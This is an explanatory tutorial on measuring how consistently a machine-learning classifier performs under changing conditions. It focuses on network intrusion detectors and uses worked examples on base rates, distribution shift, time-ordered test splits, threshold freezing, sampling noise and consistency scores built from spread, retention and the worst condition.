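# Measuring how consistently a machine-learning classifier performs under changing conditions

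## What resilience, robustness and consistency mean for a classifier

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes. A machine-learning classifier does this using a rule fitted to labelled examples during training. Intrusion detectors, malware filters and programs that screen user requests are classifiers, and many of them sort inputs into two classes, harmful and harmless. Developers measure a classifier's performance on a test set, a collection of labelled examples not used in training. Once deployed, the classifier processes traffic, the stream of inputs it receives in use, which differs from the test set and keeps changing. A consistency score is a number that summarises how little the classifier's performance or predictions vary as its inputs change.

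Suppose a company buys a network intrusion detector. For each network flow (one exchange of packets between two machines), the detector computes a score between 0 and 1 from features such as duration, port and bytes sent. The operator sets a threshold, and every flow that scores above it triggers an alarm. The developers tested the detector on 10,000 flows, 1,000 of them attacks, with excellent results. The operator connects it to a live link on which one flow in a thousand is an attack, and the analysts soon find that most of the alarms are false.

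### The basic measures

Each decision has one of four outcomes. An alarm is a true positive if the flow is an attack and a false positive if it is harmless. No alarm is a true negative if the flow is harmless and a false negative if it is an attack. The counts below assume that the detector behaves the same way in both places.

| | Test set | Live link |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks / harmless flows | 1,000 / 9,000 | 100 / 99,900 |
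| True positives (TP) | 950 | 95 |
| False negatives (FN) | 50 | 5 |
| False positives (FP) | 90 | 999 |
| True negatives (TN) | 8,910 | 98,901 |
| Accuracy = (TP + TN) / all flows | 98.6% | 99.0% |
| Recall = TP / (TP + FN) | 95% | 95% |
| False-positive rate = FP / (FP + TN) | 1% | 1% |
| Precision = TP / (TP + FP) | 91.3% | 8.7% |
| F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) | 0.93 | 0.16 |

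Recall is the share of attacks that the detector catches, and precision is the share of alarms that are real. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, which sits nearer to the lower one. The only thing that differs between the columns is the base rate, the share of inputs that belong to the class being looked for: 10% in the test set and 0.1% on the link. Writing π for the base rate, r for recall and f for the false-positive rate,

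precision = πr / (πr + (1 − π)f).

When π is small, the harmless flows are so numerous that even 1% of them swamps the real attacks.

Whether this detector held up therefore depends on the measure. Its recall stayed the same, its accuracy rose slightly, and its precision fell by nine tenths. Accuracy is the least informative of these measures, since a detector that never raised an alarm would reach 99.9% on the same link. *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), a chapter of the AI Risk Management Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, addresses this problem and advises pairing every accuracy measurement with a realistic test set that represents the expected conditions of use.

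A higher threshold means fewer false alarms but more missed attacks, so an operator could regain some precision on the live link by accepting lower recall.

### How traffic shifts

A distribution shift is a difference between the data developers used to build or test a classifier and the data it now receives. Let x be an input's features and y its true class. The joint probability P(x, y) factors as either P(x)P(y|x) or P(y)P(x|y), and the usual names for shifts depend on which factor changes.

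In **covariate shift**, P(x) changes while P(y|x) stays the same. For example, if half the company starts working from home, long encrypted sessions in the evening become more common. These sessions are no more likely to be attacks than before, but the training data contained few of them. Recall and the false-positive rate can both change, because each is an average over easy and hard flows, and the proportions of those flows have changed.

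**Label shift** is a change in P(y) with P(x|y) held fixed. The move from test set to live link described above is purely label shift. At a fixed threshold, recall and the false-positive rate depend only on P(x|y), so they stay the same, while precision rises or falls with the base rate. If a scanning campaign raised the attack share on the link from 0.1% to 5%, and the new attacks looked like the old ones, precision would rise from 8.7% to 83% with no change to the detector.

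**Concept drift** is a change in P(y|x). For example, suppose attackers start using the same remote-administration tool as the company's technicians. Flows whose features once indicated routine maintenance are now often intrusions, so even the best possible rule for last year's data is wrong about them.

These types of shift overlap more than their names suggest. By Bayes' rule, a change in P(y) with P(x|y) fixed also alters P(y|x), and real traffic tends to shift in several ways at once. *Robust Computer Vision in an Ever-Changing World* (Adhikarla, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) instead sorts shifts into changes among subgroups, adversarial changes and data of a kind unseen in training, and treats these as the building blocks of more complex shifts. For a security classifier, adversarial shift deserves its own name because an opponent chooses the shift that most degrades performance.

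### Robustness, resilience and reliability

A detector that keeps its recall through such changes might count as robust, resilient or reliable, depending on which of three common vocabularies is used. The first is NIST's framework, which NIST is currently revising. The second is ISO/IEC 22989, the AI vocabulary of the International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission. It is still in its first edition, published in 2022. The Slovenian adoption, SIST (2026), contains that text in a corrected version of December 2025, and ISO lists two amendments in development. *What is Trustworthiness characteristics matrix?*, a working page for the two bodies' joint AI subcommittee (ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42), sets out the definitions. The third vocabulary is that of systems engineering. Convenient references for it are *System Resilience*, by Brtis, Cureton and colleagues,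 and *Robustness (glossary)*, from the Guide to the Systems Engineering Body of Knowledge (SEBoK). The article *Reliability* gives the usual engineering meaning of that word.

| | NIST framework | ISO/IEC 22989 | Systems engineering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability | Performing as required, without failure, for a given time under given conditions | "property of consistent intended behaviour and results" | The probability of performing the intended functions under expected conditions |
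| Robustness | Maintaining the level of performance "under a variety of circumstances" | Maintaining it "under any circumstances" | Functioning correctly despite invalid inputs or stressful conditions |
| Resilience | Withstanding unexpected events or changes; returning to normal function afterwards | Recovering operational condition quickly after an incident | Providing the required capability when facing adversity |

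The three nearly agree on robustness, but the difference between "a variety of" circumstances and "any" circumstances matters because no test campaign can cover them all. Part 2 of the series *Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (ISO/IEC, 2023) accordingly separates demonstrating robustness, which statistical analysis can do, from proving it. Consistency scores can help demonstrate robustness but cannot prove it. "Performance" here always means how well a system does its task. The software quality reference site arc42 explains that AI developers typically use the word this way, while software engineers typically mean speed and efficiency. The AI quality standard ISO/IEC 25059 uses the term "functional correctness" in its definition of robustness.

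Robustness is also relative to a domain, the range of inputs for which the developers designed the system. ISO/IEC (2025), a draft of Part 3 of the same series, distinguishes robustness to rare or difficult inputs inside the intended domain from robustness to inputs or conditions outside it. A change in the proportions of familiar inputs can count as outside the domain. For example, a speech recogniser designed for equal numbers of male and female speakers may show different performance when 80% of speakers are men, even though it was designed for both groups. The draft does not classify such changes consistently, since it also discusses distribution shift under the in-domain heading.

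Reliability is harder to define. ISO/IEC (2024), in a proposal for a specification on *Reliability assessment of AI systems*, notes that ISO/IEC 25059 makes robustness a component of reliability, alongside maturity, availability, fault tolerance and recoverability. It also states that a reliability assessment does not determine whether a system's output is correct, secure or robust. The assessment uses failure logs to estimate the chance that a system will run without failure over a stated period. That works for a pump or a server, but for a classifier someone must first decide what counts as a failure. If each false alarm counts, the detector in the example fails about a thousand times per hundred thousand flows while working as its developers intended.

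"Resilience" causes the most trouble, because people use it for at least three different properties.

- **Steady performance.** NIST counts a system as resilient if it can withstand unexpected changes in its environment or use, which is hard to tell apart from robustness.
- **Recovery after a drop.** This is the whole of the definition in ISO/IEC 22989, and NIST uses the word in this sense too, a paragraph after the first.
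- **Resistance to deliberate manipulation.** NIST extends resilience to adversarial use of a model or its data. The ISO/IEC draft on neural networks places much the same property under robustness, with adversarial examples (inputs altered slightly in order to cause an error) as the test.

The choice of definition affects whether a detector counts as resilient. If an overload cuts a detector's recall from 95% to 20% for ten minutes and recall then returns to 95%, the detector is resilient but not robust under ISO/IEC 22989. A competing product whose recall never changed is robust, but the definition of resilience hardly applies to it because it had nothing to recover from. Engineers define resilience more broadly. Brtis and colleagues count avoiding, withstanding and recovering from adversity as its three objectives, though they report that some practitioners restrict the word to what happens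 after the adversity strikes. *Systems resilience concepts* (ISO/IEC, 2026), a standard first published in June 2026, adopts the same three capabilities. An earlier draft (ISO/IEC, 2024) also allowed the capability required under adversity to differ from the one required in normal operation. Ten minutes at 20% recall could then be acceptable, provided someone had written down the lower requirement beforehand.

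Fraunhofer's *Cyber Resilience* collects cybersecurity definitions of resilience, including the British government's. They concern the ability of whole systems and organisations to withstand cyber events and recover from them. A detector that stays online through an attack on its server can meet such a definition even if it misclassifies half of its inputs. "Resilience" is also the name of a formal measure for classifiers built from decision trees, which concerns the consistency of individual predictions.

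From here on, *robustness* means the degree to which performance holds across conditions. A condition is a specified state of the traffic, such as a month, a site, a load level or a class mix. Deliberate manipulation is also a condition, and any claim that covers it has to say so. *Resilience* means robustness together with recovery. It describes how far performance falls during a disturbance and how quickly and fully it returns, which engineers plot as a resilience curve. *Reliability* means performing as required in actual service, over a stated period and under stated conditions of use.

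### Two things that can be consistent

"Consistency" has no settled technical definition, even though the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems to perform consistently. The ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 page lists one definition, from a 2020 technical report, but marks it as deprecated. That definition concerns uniformity and freedom from contradiction among documents or parts of a system. Researchers and standards writers still use the idea, and they apply it to two different things.

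Consistency can apply to a classifier's level of performance or to its individual predictions. Adhikarla and colleagues describe robustness in the first sense, as consistency between a model's errors in training and in testing, and they accept that a model that does badly on both still counts as robust. The ISO/IEC draft uses "stability" for the second sense, meaning that the output stays the same when the input undergoes a specified perturbation.

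Ten flows are enough to show that the two can differ. The detector processes them once under light load and once under heavy load, when the network equipment samples packets, which slightly changes the features. The last column gives the true class of flows with the same features five months later, after attackers have adopted the remote-administration tool.

| Flow | True class | Alarm, light load | Alarm, heavy load | True class, five months later |
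|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | attack | no | yes | attack |
| 2 | attack | yes | no | attack |
| 3, 4, 5 | attack | yes | yes | attack |
| 6 | harmless | yes | no | harmless |
| 7 | harmless | no | yes | attack |
| 8 | harmless | no | no | attack |
| 9, 10 | harmless | no | no | harmless |

Under either load, the detector catches four of the five attacks and raises one false alarm, so accuracy, recall and precision are all 80%. A consistency score based on any of these measures would be perfect. Yet the prediction changed for flows 1, 2, 6 and 7, a flip rate of 40%. These changes matter to the analyst who investigated flow 6 for nothing and to the user whose session was flow 7.

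A run five months later, again under light load, has the same features as the earlier light-load run, so the detector raises the same alarms and the flip rate is zero. But flows 7 and 8 are now attacks, so the detector catches only four attacks out of seven. Recall falls from 80% to 57% and accuracy falls from 80% to 60%, even though the predictions haven't changed.

The second case required a change in the true classes. With two classes and fixed labels, every flip either corrects an error or creates one. If *a* flips correct errors and *b* flips create them among *n* inputs, accuracy changes by (*a* − *b*)/*n* and the flip rate is (*a* + *b*)/*n*. The change in accuracy therefore can't exceed the flip rate, and if there are no flips, accuracy stays the same. This bound no longer applies when the labels or the mix of inputs change. Operators are still tempted to rely on it because they can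 count flips without labels but need labels to measure accuracy.

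## Measuring performance separately under each traffic condition

Every performance-based consistency score starts from a set of performance figures, one for each condition. For the company's intrusion detector, this could be a table with a row for each month in service and columns for recall and false-positive rate. Summary scores compress the table into one number, so any error in the table carries over into the score. Filling in the table takes five steps:

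1. Choose the conditions before looking at any results.
2. Split the data in time order, so that all the training data is older than all the test data.
3. Freeze the classifier, which means the model, the software that turns raw traffic into features, and the threshold.
4. Count the true positives, false negatives, false positives and true negatives in each condition.
5. Calculate the performance measures from those counts and attach an interval to each one.

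### Choosing the conditions

Performance is worth measuring under the conditions the classifier is likely to meet in service. For network traffic, these usually include the time period, the site, the load, the rate of packet loss, the mix of classes and the arrival of new attack types. Testers can record traffic under a condition or create the condition artificially. Recorded traffic is realistic, but several things usually change at once. An artificial change isolates one cause but may not resemble anything that happens on a real network.

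In *When Handshakes Go Dark*, Guan, Li and colleagues (2026) used both methods on FLARE, a classifier that identifies the application or website behind an encrypted connection from packet headers and the length and direction of each packet. Their main tests used random splits of the data, and they then measured performance under several changes. Their measures include macro-F1, the unweighted average of the F1 scores for each class.

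| Change | Effect on FLARE |
|---|---|
| Different cipher suite (the set of encryption algorithms) | Accuracy falls from 98.6% to between 64.2% and 77.5% |
| Simulated retransmission of packets | Accuracy falls by at most 1.5 points |
| Simulated packet loss | Accuracy falls by up to 9.6 points, at 20% loss |
| Nearly a year without retraining, on an internet provider's backbone | Macro-F1 is still 75.2% |

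Changing the cipher suite reduced FLARE's performance far more than retransmission or moderate packet loss did, and an ordinary software update can cause such a change. A tester who had tried only the two milder conditions would have called FLARE robust. Any average over these rows therefore depends on which conditions the tester included. The last row also describes a reduced version of FLARE, because the backbone data contained no packet headers.

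In *Drift-Based Dataset Stability Benchmark*, Soukup, Plny and colleagues (2025) tracked a classifier's performance over a year of encrypted traffic from an internet provider's backbone. They trained it on the first week to recognise which service each flow belonged to. Its largest drop came in March, which they attribute to changes in the monitoring infrastructure. A table of monthly results would have shown the drop but suggested the wrong cause, so testers should record changes to their own equipment as well as the date. By contrast, performance hardly changed at weekends, even though the features shifted every weekend.

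The same procedure applies to classifiers that screen requests to AI services, where the conditions would include a request's language, length and format, such as prose, code or a table. Suppose a screen catches 92% of harmful requests in English and 70% of those in Swahili, and that 2% of harmful requests are in Swahili and the rest are in English. Its overall recall is 91.6%, which barely reflects the weaker performance in Swahili. These conditions also overlap. If most of the long requests in the test set are in English, a difference in recall between long and short requests may be partly due to language, so the tester has to compare long and short requests within each language.

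### Splitting the data in time order

A single attack campaign can produce thousands of nearly identical flows. A random split puts some of them in the training data and others in the test data, so the test includes near copies of training examples. In deployment, the classifier would process only traffic that arrives later than its training data.

*The Evaluation Protocol Is the Hidden Variable* (2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, measures how much this matters. It uses CSE-CIC-IDS2018, a public dataset that the Canadian Institute for Cybersecurity recorded on a test network over ten days, with different attacks on different days. The author trained a random forest, a gradient-boosted tree model and a small neural network to classify each flow as one of 15 types, then changed the split while keeping the models, features and data the same.

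| Split (60% training, 40% test) | What the test set contains | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Random | More flows from the same attacks | 0.79–0.82 |
| In time order within each class | Later flows of known types | 0.79–0.82 |
| In time order across the whole dataset | Later flows, including new attack types | about 0.02 |

Scores differed by at most 0.03 between models but by almost 0.8 between splits. Because the second split did not lower performance, the author concludes that new attack types caused the collapse, not gradual change in known ones. That is a fair reading of these data, but ten days is too short to reveal much gradual change.

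The figure of 0.02 also needs careful interpretation. Seven attack types appeared only after the cut, and recall on all seven was necessarily zero because a model can't output the name of a type missing from its training data. It might still have flagged these attacks under the name of another attack, which would have been useful to an analyst, but macro-F1 counts that as an error.

Bouke, Sayeed and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Level Distributional Entropy from Flow Summary Statistics for Explainable Network Intrusion Detection*, avoided this problem by classifying each flow only as an attack or harmless. They trained their models on CICIDS-2017, an earlier dataset from the same institute, with two attack types removed, then tested them on those two types mixed with harmless traffic. No model detected any of the 159 attack flows, so the new attacks raised no alarm.

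Known and new attack types should be separate conditions, because a pooled figure depends heavily on how many new types happen to appear in the test period.

Time-ordered tests also need correct timestamps. Dates in CSE-CIC-IDS2018 are written with the day before the month, and software that reads them month first merges the dataset's ten days into two.

### Freezing the model and the threshold

A fair test fixes the threshold in advance, because an operator has to set it before the traffic arrives. Zhao and Hassan (2026), in *A First-Principles Evaluation of Graph-Based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, examined detectors that treat computers as the nodes of a graph and the connections between them as edges, and flag unusual edges. One of these detectors, Pikachu, uses labelled test data to choose its threshold. Zhao and Hassan instead chose the threshold on the first half of the period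 after training and kept it fixed for the second half. On LANL, a dataset with attacks by a human red team, recall fell by 66 percentage points, and the share of attack campaigns in which Pikachu flagged at least one event fell from 60% to zero. On another dataset, OpTC, recall stayed the same but the false-positive rate rose by 35 points.

Two other detectors, Argus and Euler, set their thresholds using a random sample of earlier data. The sample depends on a seed, the number that starts the random number generator. Zhao and Hassan ran both detectors with ten seeds on each of four datasets, keeping the other settings fixed. Euler's recall differed by 70.4 points between its best and worst seeds on one dataset and by 48.0 points on another. Argus's recall differed by 35.6 points on LANL, and as many as 24 attack campaigns switched between detected and missed. If a tester drew a new sample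 every month, differences this large could appear in the monthly table even if the traffic had not changed.

Zhao and Hassan recommend calibrating on a fixed, stated period instead. This makes the result repeatable, but the threshold can still be poor. On LANL, 12.5% of the edges in the validation period were malicious, compared with 0.6% in the test period.

The software that prepares the features also needs to stay unchanged. Zhao and Hassan studied five detectors, four of which group traffic into time windows before building a graph. They measured the effect of window length using average precision, which summarises precision over all possible thresholds. Argus's average precision on OpTC fell from 0.760 with six-minute windows to 0.033 with 150-minute windows. In 11 of the 16 combinations of detector and dataset, average precision at the worst window length was more than 20% below that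 at the best.

A frozen test can also help explain a failure if the tester compares recall at the fixed threshold with AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen attack gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless flow. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. Bouke and colleagues trained a model on the Monday to Thursday traffic in CICIDS-2017, froze it, and replayed 703,000 flows from Friday in their original order. Recall was only 0.08, but AUC was 0.86. The model still ranked most attacks above most harmless flows, but most attacks scored below the threshold. A second threshold, chosen to work best on the training data, gave the same recall.

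They also divided Friday into 20 windows. In six consecutive windows, attacks made up between 46% and 99% of the flows, and recall never rose above 0.005. The paper is inconsistent about which attacks were responsible. According to its account of the windows, a denial-of-service flood caused the low recall, and recall partly recovered during port scans. But its breakdown by attack type gives a recall of 18% on the flood and 0.1% on the port scans.

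Moving a classifier to a different network can cause either kind of failure. *The Evaluation Protocol Is the Hidden Variable* reports a second experiment, in which a random forest trained on CSE-CIC-IDS2018 was applied to two days of CIC-DDoS2019, a dataset of denial-of-service floods. The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) between predicted and true classes, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect predictions, was slightly negative on both days. Adjusting the model's output probabilities using labelled flows from the start of each day raised the MCC to 0.71 on one day but to no more than 0.26 on the other, where the model had ranked the flows badly from the beginning. The experiment changed the task as well as the network, because the first dataset contains many kinds of attack and the second only floods. It therefore can't show how much of the failure came from the move alone.

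Adjusting or retraining the classifier makes it different from the frozen one, so its results belong in a separate table. Soukup and colleagues measured a mean F1 of 0.546 over the year without retraining. A second copy, which they retrained whenever a drift detector signalled a change, reached 0.857 after 33 signals. An operator who plans to retrain should fix the retraining rule in advance and test the classifier together with that rule.

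### Separating performance from the base rate

F1 falls along with precision when attacks become rarer. For base rate π, recall r and false-positive rate f,

F1 = 2πr / (π(1 + r) + (1 − π)f).

The table below holds recall at 0.90 and the false-positive rate at 0.01.

| Base rate | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| 1% | 0.48 | 0.62 |
| 0.1% | 0.08 | 0.15 |

A consistency score based on these F1 values would be very poor, even though the classifier's behavior on attacks and on harmless flows does not change across the three rows.

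The base rate can also make an improvement look like a decline. Suppose that 10% of flows are attacks in March and 1% are attacks in April. Recall rises from 0.80 to 0.90 and the false-positive rate stays at 0.01, but F1 falls from 0.85 to 0.62. To remove this effect, the tester can measure recall and the false-positive rate in each month and then calculate F1 at the same base rate for both. At a base rate of 1%, F1 rises from 0.57 in March to 0.62 in April. The unadjusted precision is still worth reporting, because it determines how many false alarms analysts must handle for each real attack detected.

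Many studies report weighted F1, which averages the F1 scores for attacks and harmless flows, weighted by class size. When most of the traffic is harmless, weighted F1 can stay high even if the classifier misses most of the attacks. In the test with two new attack types, for example, weighted F1 was above 0.97 for every model even though recall was zero.

Bouke and colleagues found a similar gap when they added random noise to the features. The model in this test used only entropy-based features, which measure how varied the packets in a flow are. They trained it on clean data, then added noise to the test data. The noise's standard deviation was a set percentage of each feature's standard deviation. The results on CICIDS-2017, where about 20% of flows are attacks, were as follows.

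| Noise | Recall | Weighted F1 | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.986 | 0.965 | 0.996 |
| 5% | 0.521 | 0.855 | 0.811 |
| 10% | 0.443 | 0.826 | 0.743 |
| 25% | 0.360 | 0.786 | 0.663 |

With 5% noise, the model missed almost half of the attacks, but weighted F1 fell by only 0.11. Recall alone can also mislead. On CICIDS-2018, recall fell from 0.382 to 0.234 at 5% noise, then rose to 0.312 at 25%, when AUC was 0.497, about the same as guessing. A model that is guessing can increase its recall by raising more alarms, so each recall figure needs a false-positive rate beside it. The noise in this test was artificial. Real packet loss or sampling would probably distort related features together, so these results show that the model is sensitive to small errors but don't predict its recall under any particular load.

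A change in class mix can even make a classifier appear to improve on a network it has never seen. Bouke and colleagues trained a model on CICIDS-2018 that scored a weighted F1 of 0.720 on held-out flows from that dataset and 0.757 on CICIDS-2017. On CICIDS-2017, its recall was 0.490 and its false-positive rate was 0.191. Those two rates would give a weighted F1 of 0.72 with the class mix of CICIDS-2018, so the apparent improvement comes from the larger share of harmless flows in CICIDS-2017.

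Recall can still change with the mix of attack types. Suppose a detector catches 95% of port scans and 40% of botnet flows. Its recall is 89.5% if nine in ten attacks are port scans and the rest are botnet flows, but 67.5% if the two types are equally common. Testers can measure recall separately for each attack type to account for this. The weight each type should get in an overall score depends on how often it occurs in real use.

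### Allowing for sampling noise

Two samples of the same traffic usually give different results. If a classifier's true accuracy is *p* and the tester measures it on *n* independent inputs, the standard deviation of the measured accuracy is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). For an accuracy of 0.90 and 200 inputs, this is 2.1 percentage points, so the 95% interval is about ±4.2 points. If the tester used 200 inputs each month for a year, the best and worst months would differ by about 7 points on average, even if the true accuracy never changed.

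The same formula works for recall, with *n* as the number of attacks. Measuring a recall of 0.90 to within 3 points takes about 385 attacks. At a base rate of 0.1%, a tester would need roughly 385,000 flows to find that many. Sampling attacks and harmless flows separately usually takes less work, and it biases neither recall nor the false-positive rate.

For small samples and for results near 0% or 100%, testers need an exact or Wilson interval, because the simple formula is unreliable. For example, the study by Bouke and colleagues had 159 new attack flows, 157 botnet and 2 infiltration, and the models caught none of them. If the flows are treated as independent, catching 0 of 157 botnet flows rules out a true recall above about 2%, with 95% confidence. Catching 0 of 2 infiltration flows is compatible with any recall up to 78%, so the test gives almost no information about how well the models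 detect infiltration.

When there are several conditions, the tester can estimate how much of the variation between them is real. The observed variance is, on average, the sum of the real variance and the sampling variance. For *K* conditions with measured accuracies *p*₁ to *p*ₖ and sample sizes *n*₁ to *n*ₖ, the steps are:

1. Calculate the observed variance *s*² of the *K* accuracies, dividing by *K* − 1.
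2. Calculate *p*ᵢ(1 − *p*ᵢ)/(*n*ᵢ − 1) for each condition and take the average. This is the estimated sampling variance.
3. Subtract the second figure from the first. If the result is negative, set it to zero.

Suppose the measured accuracies over six months are 92%, 88%, 91%, 86%, 93% and 90%, with 200 inputs each month. In squared percentage points, the observed variance is 6.8 and the sampling variance is 4.5. The difference is 2.3, so the estimated real standard deviation is 1.5 points, compared with an observed one of 2.6. Even this smaller estimate is uncertain, because by a chi-squared test, a classifier with constant accuracy would produce at least this much variation nearly one time in five. With 5,000 inputs each month, the same six accuracies would have a sampling variance of only 0.2, and almost all of the variation would be real.

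The subtraction matters most when samples differ in size. A site with 100 labelled flows tends to have more extreme results than one with 10,000, so without a correction it is more likely to appear to be the worst site.

These formulas assume independent inputs, but a detector tends to catch or miss all the flows of one campaign together. Suppose a test set has 200 attack flows from 20 campaigns, with ten flows in each, and the correlation between outcomes within a campaign is 0.5. The variance is then 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5 times as large as the formula gives. For a recall of 0.90, the standard deviation rises from 2.1 to 5.0 percentage points, so the 200 flows give only as much precision as about 36 independent ones. A bootstrap, which recalculates the result on many random resamples of the test set, can account for this correlation if it resamples whole campaigns instead of individual flows.

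Such an interval reflects only the choice of test inputs. In the experiment with three ways of splitting the data, the bootstrap interval for the random forest's macro-F1 under the last split ran from 0.0213 to 0.0216. It was this narrow because the model gave nearly the same prediction for every flow, and a different cut date could have produced a very different score. The interval also excludes the seed effects that Zhao and Hassan measured. If a tester sets a new random threshold for each condition, the variance between seeds adds to the variation between conditions, and the tester has to subtract it as well. If the tester uses one frozen threshold for all conditions, a different seed changes every row of the table at once, and the tester has to repeat the whole test with several seeds to measure the size of that change.

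## Scores built from spread, retention and the worst condition

The simplest consistency scores use the results from each condition to measure how widely performance varies, how much of the original performance remains when conditions change, or how low performance falls in the worst condition. These scores can rank the same classifiers in opposite orders.

Suppose a tester measures the accuracy of three intrusion detectors under five conditions. Each condition contains equal numbers of attack and harmless flows, so guessing gives an accuracy of 0.50, and the samples are large enough that sampling noise is negligible. Condition 1 is ordinary traffic and is the reference. Detector C labels every flow harmless.

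| Detector | Condition 1 | Condition 2 | Condition 3 | Condition 4 | Condition 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.64 |
| B | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| C | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

In the formulas below, *p*ᵢ is the accuracy in condition *i*, *K* is the number of conditions, *m* is the mean accuracy and *c* is the accuracy of guessing.

| Score | Formula | A | B | C |
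|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | *m* = Σ*p*ᵢ / *K* | 0.86 | 0.77 | 0.50 |
| Range | max *p*ᵢ − min *p*ᵢ | 0.31 | 0.02 | 0 |
| Standard deviation | *s* = √(Σ(*p*ᵢ − *m*)² / *K*) | 0.113 | 0.006 | 0 |
| Coefficient of variation (CV) | *s* / *m* | 0.131 | 0.008 | 0 |
| Lowest retention | min *p*ᵢ / *p*₁ | 0.67 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| Lowest chance-corrected retention | min (*p*ᵢ − *c*) / (*p*₁ − *c*) | 0.31 | 0.93 | undefined |
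| Worst-condition accuracy | min *p*ᵢ | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.50 |

Classifier A ranks first by mean score, and B ranks first by score in the worst condition. C ranks first by coefficient of variation and by plain retention, although it never catches an attack.

### Spread

The range, standard deviation and CV depend on the distances between the accuracies. A detector's standard deviation is zero whether it is always right or always wrong. The constant-classifier objection extends this to a program that gives every input the same answer. Its accuracy stays the same as long as the class mix does, so no useful detector can have a smaller spread.

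The CV divides the standard deviation by the mean to adjust for level, but the adjustment is small. A's standard deviation is 18 times B's, and its CV is still 16 times B's. The CV also depends on whether the tester uses accuracies or error rates. Suppose one detector scores 0.99 and 0.97 under two conditions and another scores 0.64 and 0.60. The first looks steadier when the CV is calculated from accuracies (0.01 against 0.03), but the second looks steadier when it is calculated from error rates (0.05 against 0.50).

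Dai and Berleant (2021), in *Benchmarking Robustness of Deep Learning Classifiers Using Two-Factor Perturbation*, show the level of accuracy as well as its variation by plotting mean accuracy against CV. They trained each of three image-recognition networks (AlexNet, ResNet50 and VGG-19) separately on nine versions of a small set of photographs from the CIFAR-10 dataset, which gave 27 classifiers. One version was clean, and the other eight contained salt-and-pepper noise (random black and white pixels), Gaussian noise, rotation, or two of these in sequence. They tested every classifier on 69 sets of images, one clean and 68 degraded, mostly by two perturbations in sequence. They combined perturbations because real images often suffer from several at once, as when a car's camera vibrates in fog.

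The reference point on the plot is the same network trained on clean images, and it divides the plot into four quadrants. Classifiers in the best quadrant have a higher mean and a lower CV than the reference. The table shows the three reference classifiers and, for each network, one classifier trained with both kinds of noise.

| Network and training images | Mean accuracy | CV | Lowest accuracy | Highest accuracy |
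|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, clean | 85.25% | 2.28% | 83.18% | 92.08% |
| AlexNet, salt-and-pepper then Gaussian | 89.67% | 1.04% | 87.96% | 91.38% |
| VGG-19, clean | 91.13% | 3.98% | 86.38% | 94.92% |
| VGG-19, Gaussian then salt-and-pepper | 91.18% | 1.83% | 88.94% | 92.94% |
| ResNet50, clean | 88.56% | 2.56% | 85.46% | 91.50% |
| ResNet50, salt-and-pepper then Gaussian | 81.97% | 0.12% | 81.72% | 82.18% |

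Training on noisy images moved AlexNet and VGG-19 into the best quadrant. The ResNet50 in the last row has the lowest CV of all 27 classifiers and also the lowest mean accuracy. VGG-19 trained on clean images has the highest CV, yet its accuracy on its worst test set is higher than that ResNet50's accuracy on its best. Ranking by CV alone would therefore place this ResNet50 first and VGG-19 last, although VGG-19 is the more useful classifier. The four classifiers with the lowest CVs, all versions of ResNet50, also have the four lowest means, but this pattern does not extend to the rest of the ranking, and the correlation between CV and mean accuracy across all 27 classifiers is only 0.096.

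Those four networks may have performed no better than chance. Their mean accuracies lie between 81.97% and 82.27%. CIFAR-10 has ten equally common classes, and accuracy can be averaged over ten yes-or-no decisions, one for each class. A network that gave every image the same class would misclassify 90% of the images, and each mistake would make two of the ten decisions wrong, so its average accuracy would be 1 − 0.9 × 2/10 = 82%. The paper does not explain how it calculated accuracy, so this is conjecture, but it would also explain why no accuracy in the results is below 80%, even for noisy images rotated by 60 degrees. If it is right, the benchmark's most consistent classifiers are real examples of detector C.

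Dai and Berleant conclude that training on two perturbations improves consistency. The average CV fell from 2.94% with clean training images to 1.82% with one perturbation and 1.42% with two. Their claim about the worst test set is weaker than it looks, because the lowest accuracies in the individual results hardly changed, averaging 85.0% for clean images, 84.8% for one perturbation and 85.4% for two. The text gives an average lowest accuracy of 89.57% for two perturbations, but that is also the number it gives for the average highest accuracy.

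### Retention

Retention is performance under a changed condition divided by performance under the reference condition. It is useful because it measures how much of the advertised accuracy will be left, but a lower reference score raises it. Suppose two detectors both score 0.76 after a software update. If one scored 0.95 before the update and the other 0.78, their retentions are 0.80 and 0.97, even though they now perform equally well. A developer could raise retention by making a detector worse on ordinary traffic.

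The accuracy of guessing also sets a floor on retention. With balanced classes, a detector that starts at 0.95 and ends up guessing still has a retention of 0.53, and one that starts at 0.60 has 0.83. Chance correction removes this floor by subtracting the accuracy of guessing from both the starting and ending accuracy. A's worst retention then falls from 0.67 to (0.64 − 0.50) / (0.95 − 0.50) = 0.31. The uncorrected figure doesn't show that A has lost more than two thirds of its advantage over guessing in condition 5. B barely changes, from 0.97 to 0.93. A low starting accuracy is still a benefit after the correction. The two detectors that end at 0.76 have corrected retentions of 0.58 and 0.93.

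For C, the corrected formula gives 0/0. Retention is undefined because the detector has no advantage to retain, and if software reports 0 or 1 instead, the tester should state that convention. Detectors slightly better than guessing are a bigger problem, because the formula returns a number that can be far from the true value. Suppose a detector's true accuracy is 0.51 in both conditions, so its true retention is 1, and the tester uses 1,000 flows for each condition. Measured accuracies of 0.52 and 0.50 would give a retention of 0, while 0.505 and 0.52 would give 4. Errors of this size are routine with 1,000 flows. Chance-corrected retention is therefore meaningful only if the reference accuracy is clearly above chance.

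When the class mix differs between conditions, so does the accuracy of guessing. If the share of attacks falls from 10% to 1%, C's accuracy rises from 0.90 to 0.99 and its plain retention is 1.10. A simple remedy uses recall *r* and the false-positive rate *f*. With balanced classes, accuracy minus 0.5 equals (*r* − *f*)/2, so the corrected retention is the same as

(*r*ᵢ − *f*ᵢ) / (*r*₁ − *f*₁).

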